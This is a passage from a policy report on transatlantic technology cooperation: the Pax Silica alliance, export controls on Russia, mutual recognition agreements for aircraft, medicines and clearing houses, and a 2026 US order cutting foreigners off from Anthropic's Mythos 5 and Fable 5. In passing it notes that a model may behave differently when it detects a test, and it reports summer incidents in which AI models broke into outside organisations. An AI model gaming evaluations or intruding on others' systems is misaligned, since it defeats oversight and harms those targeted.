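In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says its signatories will reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology, but it does not name China or commit them to any specific control.

Neither the EU nor the Netherlands signed at first, although officials from both attended the launch. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, spoke in January of "philosophical differences" with the EU over software and AI, according to the news service Science|Business. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, told Science|Business that Washington was pressing the EU to relax its rules as a condition of joining. Trump was also threatening to take over Greenland at the time, and Helberg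 had said that members must be "fundamentally aligned" with the United States on geopolitics.

If Washington wanted that concession, it did not get it. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU had just proposed its sovereignty package, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on schedule five weeks later. The Netherlands and Germany also joined in June, at a summit in Washington. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, reported that France was much less enthusiastic and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

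After the summit, the group had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean thinks the group is useful but acknowledges complaints that it is unfocused and non-binding. Canada, a founding NATO member with large mineral reserves, did not belong to the group, while Kazakhstan was due to join. The declaration was easy for the EU to sign because it did not change any laws or stop any sales.

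The State Department then tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected to its vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

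The ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration agreed on common definitions of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they want to protect (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy frameworks. In American usage the term often means lighter regulation, so European governments had some reason to worry about their AI rules.

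Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission expected to sign the declaration later that week, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The report notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China, both of which CoCom had.

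The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project of up to $50 million would use AI to check cargo passing through Panama.

Pax Silica has not yet faced a costly test, but the MATCH Act may be the first. Two weeks after the San Francisco meeting, three of the group's members were among the governments arguing with Washington over ASML. The members' shared commitment to protect sensitive technology did not settle which machines ASML may repair.

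### The controls on Russia

The allies worked together much better against Russia. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced broad export controls, and the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada adopted similar ones within days. The allies had jointly planned these controls for weeks. Later they drew up a Common High-Priority List of goods that Russia needs for weapons, such as chips and computer-controlled machine tools, and coordinated their blacklists of companies.

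Washington used the Foreign Direct Product Rule here too, but exempted every country that adopted comparable controls. South Korea had hesitated and was not on the first list of exempt countries. Its companies needed American licences for many of their sales to Russia, so it tightened its own controls and received an exemption about a week later. The rule therefore penalised countries that stayed out without reducing the authority of governments that had already agreed.

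Export controls on Russia cost Europe far more than they cost the United States. The EU sold about €89 billion of goods to Russia in 2021, against roughly $6 billion from the United States, and by 2023 EU sales had fallen by more than half. EU governments must renew the measures unanimously every six months, and have repeatedly done so even though Hungary threatened several times to block them.

The controls have gaps. Russian imports of priority goods fell sharply in 2022 and then largely recovered, with much of the trade passing through China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Governments also exempted some imports from the wider sanctions. Belgium kept Russian diamonds off the EU's list until the end of 2023, and Hungary kept its pipeline oil. But no large ally abandoned the chip controls, partly because Russia had bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips, so chip companies in every allied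 country could leave the market with little loss.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Did the allies want the control themselves? | How Washington sought it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's main list, 1950–1994 | Mostly | Unanimous agreement | Lasted, with large cuts |
| Extra controls on China, 1952–1957 | Few did after the Korean War | Pressure in wartime | Britain left, others followed |
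| Pipeline ban, 1982 | No | Orders to European companies | Reagan lifted it within five months |
| EUV machines, since 2019 | The Dutch accepted it | Private talks | In force |
| DUV machines, since 2023 | Partly | Talks, then threats | In force, with a dispute over servicing |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | No | American rule that ranked allies | Washington withdrew it |
| Russia, since 2022 | Yes | Joint planning, exemptions for partners | In force, with leaks through other countries |

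The best predictor of whether an ally accepts export controls is whether its government believes the sales endanger its own country. European governments believed this about Russia in 2022, but in 1982 many thought that buying Soviet gas made war less likely. Most are somewhere in between on China, so the Dutch have accepted a narrow control but resist a broad one. The size of exporters' losses does not explain these results by itself. Europe gave up tens of billions of euros in sales to Russia but would not give up the Soviet pipeline contracts, which were worth much less.

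Consent also mattered. When allies could refuse controls, as in CoCom, they enforced most of those they accepted, but when Washington ordered their companies to comply, allied governments defended the companies, including governments that would probably have agreed to weaker controls. The US threat against the Netherlands in 2024 is a partial exception, but the Dutch only modestly extended their existing controls, and Washington granted an exemption in return.

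Allies also consider whether American exporters stop selling. This matters less than the other conditions, because CoCom survived the exceptions Washington obtained for its own companies in the 1970s. Still, American grain sales made it easy for European ministers to refuse controls in 1982, as H200 chip sales do now, and ministers can cite those sales without political harm at home.

The target's ability to retaliate has changed more since the Cold War than any other condition. Moscow could threaten Europe's gas supply, and carried out the threat in 2022, but the allies could buy gas from other sellers. They have very few sellers of refined rare earths other than China, and new refineries will take years. An ally that expects Beijing to retaliate needs help with the damage, and neither the MATCH Act nor the San Francisco Declaration promises any.

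These conditions give the "rivals first" position limited support. A shared rival has been enough to get the allies to agree on a short list of goods that are clearly dangerous and hard to buy elsewhere, such as EUV machines, but not on everything Washington would like to add. Calcara and Meyers suggest starting with older types of chips, where European and American manufacturers both fear cheap Chinese competition. No one would have to give up exports, but the two sides would have to coordinate import barriers, which they failed to do for steel.

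## Agreements on aircraft, medicines and clearing houses that lasted

European airlines fly Boeing jets largely on the basis of American safety certificates, and American pharmacies sell medicines from factories that only European officials have inspected recently. Governments have kept up this kind of mutual recognition for their own companies, even for products that can kill people, although their first broad attempt at it mostly failed.

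### The six sectors of 1998

In the early 1990s, American exporters feared that the EU's new single market would shut them out. The Trans-Atlantic Business Dialogue, a group of American and European chief executives, campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the possible savings above $1.5 billion. After four years of talks, the European Community and the United States signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998).

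Without changing any safety rule, the agreement let a laboratory in the exporting country test goods against the importing country's rules. A French maker of radio equipment, for instance, could have a French laboratory test a product against American limits and then sell it in the United States without a second test. Each side had to accept the laboratories that the other picked.

| Sector | What happened |
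|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never started |
| Drug factory inspections | Never started on the 1998 terms |
| Medical devices | Defunct in 2003 after an extra transition period |

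The sectors where the agreement worked accounted for only about a fifth of the trade it was supposed to cover. The dates come from *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016).

These sectors also needed it least. Telecoms companies were already moving to international standards, and in 1998 the EU began letting them declare for themselves that their equipment complied. American boat builders mostly kept using the European certifiers they already knew. The boat annex lapsed after the EU added noise and emission limits that the annex did not cover.

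Two American agencies blocked the other three annexes. The agreement required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which approves laboratories that test electrical goods, to rely on European authorities to check European laboratories. OSHA insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, began charging for the reviews in October 2000, and rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. The Commission thought this broke the agreement. European officials already considered the electrical annex unfair, because American exporters could declare their own goods safe in Europe while European exporters needed an approved laboratory.

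The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether 15 European countries inspected drug factories as well as it did. It wanted to study each country's laws and practices, and said it had no extra money for the work. Both points were reasonable, but Canada assessed the same 15 systems in less time. One FDA official said the agency would not compromise its duty to protect health for the sake of the trade balance. Progress on medical devices was also slow. By December 2001 neither side was ready to list any testing bodies, and in the following year the FDA confirmed only two European ones, according to its report *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002).

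Trade negotiators had promised something that only OSHA and the FDA could deliver, and the two agencies, in Putnam's terms, refused to ratify the deal. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, add that the EU, to balance the package, had included three sectors where its exporters were strong, and that the problems accumulated in those three.

In 2004 the Commission drew the same lesson, that a political deal cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out, and decided to sign no more agreements of this type with Washington. The two sides did sign an agreement that year on 49 types of ship equipment, which was easy because both already applied International Maritime Organization rules.

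### The second attempt at drug inspections

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that medicines are clean, correctly dosed and properly documented. American and European regulators sometimes inspected the same well-run factory in the same year, which left fewer inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere. By the 2010s the FDA therefore had its own reason to want the two sides to recognize each other's inspections, as trade officials had promised in 1998.

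Congress removed the legal obstacles in 2012. A new law let the FDA recognize foreign inspectors it judged capable. It also let the FDA share trade secrets from inspection reports with foreign governments that could protect them, without first asking the company. Recognition would have been of little use without this second power, because inspection reports contain many trade secrets.

EU countries already audited one another, with officials from two countries examining the inspectorate of a third. FDA staff then began observing these audits, starting with British and Norwegian auditors' examination of Sweden's inspectorate, and had observed 13 more by early 2017, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition promises new framework for pharmaceutical inspections*. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes the method. The auditors score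 an inspectorate on 78 indicators drawn from an international scheme to which more than 50 authorities belong. The FDA then does its own assessment, reading samples of inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest rules. A "capable" authority needs legal powers, trained staff, enough money and the means to stop bad medicines, but its procedures need not match American ones. The EU assessed the FDA in return.

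In 2017 the two sides rewrote the drug annex, and that November the FDA recognized inspections by the first eight countries. It added others in batches. RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* reported that the agreement allowed termination if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognized the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July, but it accepted Slovak inspections of human medicines only for a narrow class of ingredients for oral drugs. It also excludes sterile medicines from its recognition of Malta (FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*).

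The FDA's assessments continued through the steel tariffs of 2018. The agency had recognized half of the 28 EU countries before Trump and Juncker met, although a statement in Wired-Gov's *EU-U.S. trade talks* (2019) credited their trade truce for the completed work. The FDA finished assessing Europe's veterinary medicine authorities on 29 May 2026, while the US and EU were quarreling over tariffs and digital rules. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on American inspections in third countries, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

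Each side kept more control over inspections than the word "recognition" suggests. The agreement covers routine inspections but not yet human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma. Both sides may still send their own inspectors at any time, and they may react differently to the same report. The FDA made 169 drug inspections in the EU in fiscal 2022, according to *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?*. Its inspections in Germany fell from 68 in 2019 to 36 in 2022, though the pandemic probably explains part of that drop.

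Consumer groups had opposed mutual recognition. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of American and European consumer organizations, held that governments should never use it in sensitive sectors such as public health. The FDA's behavior in 1998 suggests that many regulators agreed. The agency's audits answered much of the objection, because it now relies on inspectors whose work it has examined.

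### Aviation safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies a new Airbus. The other authority then validates the certificate with a smaller review. Its reviewers concentrate on unusual ways of proving compliance, points where American and European rules differ, and new features, which they rely on others to tell them about.

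Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and it acted on data from a single sensor. Boeing classed an unintended activation as a "major" failure, not "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed a less rigorous analysis. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the European reviewers as new or critical. They studied the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays, and validated the aircraft in March 2017.

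On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a sensor failed, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, and EASA adopted it the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft the next day. EASA grounded it in Europe on 12 March, and Canada and the FAA followed on 13 March. Regulators normally wait for the authority that certified an aircraft to act, so EASA's decision publicly showed that it lacked confidence in the FAA.

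EASA also refused to accept the American repair plan as it stood. On 1 April 2019 it told the FAA that it would review the whole flight control system, including parts that had played no role in the crashes. About 20 of its experts spent some 20 months on the review (EASA (2020)), running their own flight tests and simulator sessions. They found that a fault in a bundle of wires could also push the nose down, and Boeing had to separate the wires.

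The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. Both regulators required the same physical changes, so American and European airlines fly identical aircraft, as Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* reported. EASA's operating rules differed from the FAA's by letting European pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning and by banning landing approaches that need the most precise navigation.

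The transatlantic aviation safety agreement survived the Boeing 737 Max crashes, but it had helped to cause the problem. Europe's reliance on American certification had failed to keep passengers safe, and 346 people had died. According to AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the agreement had steadily reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, and that EASA would now be more independent. The two agencies kept cooperating on the repairs, while EASA drew its own conclusions.

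Washington did not punish Europe for keeping Boeing's best-selling aircraft on the ground for 22 months. The tariffs it imposed on Airbus planes during that time were over subsidies. It probably helped that the FAA grounded the same aircraft a day after EASA did, which made it hard to accuse EASA of acting for Airbus.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract. If one of them goes bankrupt, the clearing house pays the other, using deposits, called margin, that it collected from both. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed to move far more derivatives into clearing houses, so the failure of a clearing house could now bring down several large banks.

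Banks on each side of the Atlantic use clearing houses on the other. Under European law, EU banks could use an American clearing house without heavy extra costs only if the European Commission found American rules equivalent to the EU's. The two sides argued about equivalence for more than three years, mostly over margin.

EU rules required enough margin on exchange-traded contracts to cover two days of price movements, while the American minimum was one day. If a contract's daily price changes are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000, covering 99 percent of one-day losses takes a margin of about $2,330 (2.33 × $1,000). Over two days the standard deviation grows by the square root of two, so the margin rises to about $3,300, or 41 percent more.

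On customers' money, however, the American rules could be stricter, so each side had grounds to call the other lax. The American rules required margin for each customer separately, while the European rules let a clearing house offset the positions of customers of the same broker against each other. If one customer has bought ten contracts and another has sold ten, a clearing house using the American method collects margin on all 20, or $46,600. Under the European method it could collect nothing, since the positions cancel out.

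The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs* (2016) sets out the settlement that the American regulator reached with the European Commission on 10 February 2016. American clearing houses that wanted recognition would apply the two-day standard to their members' own positions and hold enough money to survive the failure of their two largest members. They would do this through their internal rules, so American regulations did not change. The European Commission exempted American farm contracts traded in the United States. The American regulator would accept European clearing houses' compliance with most EU rules in place of its own, and European regulators were considering whether to let those clearing houses use a method closer to the American one for customers.

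A deadline helped the two regulators reach agreement. EU law would require clearing for certain contracts from 21 June 2016, and without a deal EU firms would probably have stopped using American clearing houses, as Gibson Dunn (2016) explained. Both regulators had also started from the same international principles, so they disagreed more about numbers than about aims.

Brexit brought the first serious test of the 2016 settlement. London's clearing houses were about to leave the EU, and in 2017 the Commission proposed direct EU supervision of the most important foreign clearing houses. Christopher Giancarlo, then head of the CFTC, said that applying this to American clearing houses would break the settlement, and threatened to retaliate. The EU passed the law in 2019 but has applied direct supervision only to two British clearing houses. The CFTC remains the main supervisor of American ones.

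### What each side accepted and could still refuse

| Agreement | What each side accepts | Did the regulators want it? | How a side can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 annexes on electrical goods, drugs and devices | Testers or inspectors that the other side vouches for | No | Little room on paper, so the agencies stalled |
| Drug inspections, 2017 | Reports from inspectorates it has audited | Yes | Inspect again, or act differently on the report |
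| Aviation safety, 2011 | Certificates, after a shorter review | Yes | Ground the aircraft or add conditions |
| Clearing houses, 2016 | The other side's daily supervision | Yes, after three years | Withdraw the recognition |

The agreements that lasted gave regulators more room to reject each other's decisions. Regulators have to answer for deaths and bank failures at home, so they will not promise to give up their own checks. OSHA and the FDA refused to carry out a promise of that kind. EASA could stay in the aviation agreement after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, because it had been free to overrule the FAA.

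Drug regulators also share evidence but make their own decisions. A European authority can close its file on a factory based on an American inspector's report, but the FDA's conclusion does not bind it. Aviation regulators come closer to accepting each other's decisions, and that reliance went wrong.

Narrow scope also helped. The 1998 negotiators put six industries into one package, and a dispute over electrical goods at one point threatened the whole package. Each later agreement covered one industry and involved one or two agencies on each side. The FDA also recognized countries one at a time, so a slow inspectorate in Slovakia did not delay recognition of Sweden's.

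Courts have so far played no part in these agreements, unlike in the data transfer deals. Recognizing a foreign drug inspector takes away no one's fundamental rights, and the companies that could afford to sue save money under the agreements. Congress had also passed a law for drug inspections, whereas the data negotiators had to work around a surveillance statute that nobody would change.

Governments can also use the right to refuse as leverage in other disputes, so technical agencies can protect an agreement only while their governments do not interfere. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse to put pressure on Switzerland in talks on a wider treaty. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not certified several American business jets.

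### Whether frontier AI is too new for this

These agreements may be weak precedents for AI because they covered fields with mature tests. Engineers have known for decades how to test a wing, and drug inspectors follow shared rules. Nobody can say with similar confidence that a frontier model is safe, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The American and European industries were also evenly matched. Boeing needs European customers and Airbus needs American ones, so both governments lose if certification breaks down. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, so Europe would accept American test results far more often than the United States would accept European ones.

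The drug case is the best reply to the point about tests, because inspectors already had mature methods in 1998 and the annex still failed. Between then and 2017 the FDA gained a law, a motive and several years of watching European auditors at work. Much of what had been missing was knowledge of the other side's inspectors. The FDA assesses the inspectorate, asking whether it has legal access to what it inspects, can keep companies' secrets, and has trained staff without conflicts of interest. The same questions would suit an AI testing institute today. An institute that passed would not need a new audit for every model, which matters because the FDA took five years to assess all of Europe and developers release new models every few months.

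This reply has limits. The FDA joined the international inspection scheme in 2011, so common standards had also improved between the two attempts. A good institute with poor tests can still approve a dangerous model, just as competent European reviewers approved the 737 MAX without being told what to look for.

The imbalance between the industries is a harder problem. In 1998 Europe's complaint that the electrical annex favored American exporters helped to end the annex. But reciprocity doesn't have to depend on how many companies each side has. The FDA relies on inspectors in small countries because they save it work, and Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same for American testers even without a British frontier industry. That gives the testers a reason to cooperate, though it does little for an American developer that wants to avoid European tests.

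Drug auditors also scored against a set of 78 indicators. Governments would have to write a similar set for AI testers, and the joint testing exercises their institutes already run are the natural place to start.

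## The June 2026 order that cut allies off from two American models

The aviation and drug agreements preserved each government's right to refuse a foreign product, but they do not limit its power to keep domestic products from foreigners. The US government used that power in June 2026, when it ordered an American company to withhold two AI models from every foreigner, including the British testers who had helped check one of them before its release. Allies that depend on American models or want to test them have to consider how easily Washington could do this again.

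### The spring dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. The company gave a preview to a small group of organisations under its Project Glasswing programme, rather than putting the model on general sale, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Most were American companies, such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the preview and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

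The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos and got four or five meetings, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. The top American banks already had access to Mythos. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks were among the most alarmed, because Mythos could quickly expose software flaws and the financial sector still relies on aging systems.

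Washington was at least part of the obstacle. An official speaking anonymously to the Wall Street Journal said the White House opposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse and said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for the federal government, including the National Security Agency. An ally could meet every security condition and still be turned away for the second reason, which has nothing to do with safety.

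Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the company perhaps wanted only the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. He said the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while the British institute had a proven record. The FDA took a similar view of European drug inspectors before it audited them.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to demand that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to Anthropic's model. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security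 model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and in early June the two sides were still negotiating terms, Agence Europe reported.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went on general sale. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreigners from both. The government had learned of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

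Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can do this without publishing a rule or asking for comments first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

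The department relied partly on a 2018 law that lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a separate regulation that lets it require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country.

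The letter also stretched the usual meaning of "export". A European who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not a copy of the model, which runs on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government dropped the controls later that month, which probably left a court little to decide.

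Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

European governments had fewer ways to resist than in the 1982 pipeline dispute, because nobody in Europe had a copy of Fable 5 to keep running. In 1982, they could tell companies on their own soil to ship the turbines anyway.

### What the allies lost

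ENISA lost a promise of access from Anthropic, and the negotiations over it stalled. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted ENISA and NATO among the European bodies that lost access, which is wrong, or at least premature, for ENISA.

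Britain got the same treatment as every other foreign country, even though it had the best-regarded testers of any ally and a working relationship with the developer. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private companies. When Downing Street asked the White House for an exception, it was told there was "zero chance".

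The practical harm was small, because most foreign customers had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access and got it back within three weeks. But they had no notice and no date for its return, and a hospital or power company that had built its defenses on the model would have had to replace it over a weekend.

### "Trusted partners" at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, several delegations raised the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, said a diplomat cited in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

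If the partners are countries, the scheme resembles the exemptions Washington gave governments with comparable controls on Russia, and their governments could negotiate the conditions. If the partners are companies, Washington chooses them one at a time, such as a French bank or a German network operator, and the French and German governments have little say.

Von der Leyen argued at the summit that wider access served both sides' interests because their financial systems are connected and they use each other's technology. President Macron said he expected progress within weeks. In the joint statement, leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The access scheme remained under discussion.

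The phrase soon appeared in American policy with a narrower meaning. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners Anthropic then announced were all American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure, so they received the exemption before the allies that had proposed it for themselves.

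### How access returned

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed which foreign partners to readmit.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what Anthropic promised in return. It would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic made all of these commitments to the US government, and no ally helped set them or has a right to see the results.

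By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the agency had waited five months since Anthropic's first announcement but received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defense and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

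In the same weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said this might be a single decision rather than a policy.

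| Who | Before 12 June | After the order | Latest known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users abroad | Fable 5, on general sale for three days | No access until 1 July | Fable models on general sale |
| British AI Security Institute | Tested the Mythos preview and Fable 5's safeguards | No access, exception refused | No Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| ENISA | Invited to use Mythos, terms unsettled | Invitation stalled | Mythos 5 since September, for defense only, without 5.1 |

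Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organisations in security and biomedical research apply for access through Anthropic's verification programmes. An allied agency can presumably apply too, but Anthropic decides whom to admit, and the process gives a government no assurance about the next model or the next letter from the Commerce Department.

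### Whether Brussels has used its own powers

The AI Office had no enforcement powers when the order came in June. When it gained them on 2 August, the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. The unit that would examine the models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

It has used the mildest of those powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests from the perspective of the companies' representatives. When asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier reminded reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen,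 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the EU had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, in which the companies' models had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what had changed since. Three civil society groups were urging EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations and, if needed, fines (their letter is summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)). As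 of early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model.

The Next Web gave the AI Act too much credit when it treated ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act working as designed. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, not the Act's enforcer, and it got Mythos 5 through negotiation. The Act's approaching enforcement powers may have helped the negotiators, but OpenAI handed over its models without a similar struggle, so the companies' own choices probably explain more.

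It is also unclear whether the AI Office's powers would have helped in June, because the Act gives Brussels power over companies that want to sell in Europe but not over a government that forbids them to. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable 5 on 13 June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply, and breaking US export law can bring criminal charges. The AI Office could have fined Anthropic for refusing, but its heaviest sanction is to take a model off the European market, and Washington had already done that on 12 June.

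### Washington's case

American officials published very little reasoning, so the case for the order has to be inferred from the circumstances. Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that in a government test it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. If the safeguards on the public version might fail, officials could reasonably want it offline while they checked. A foreign intelligence service can rent an account in an allied country as easily as in its own, so an exception for allies would have left a gap.

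Anthropic had also invited this treatment to some extent by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word". Within eighteen days, the order had produced a stronger safeguard from Anthropic and promises of early testing for the government, which is more than the AI Office has publicly obtained from any company.

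The best evidence against the order comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do what the report described. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from China.

The order may also have had as much to do with Anthropic as with foreigners. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them without restrictions, and in March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness. However, on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another American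 developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which points toward a real security concern.

### The allies' case

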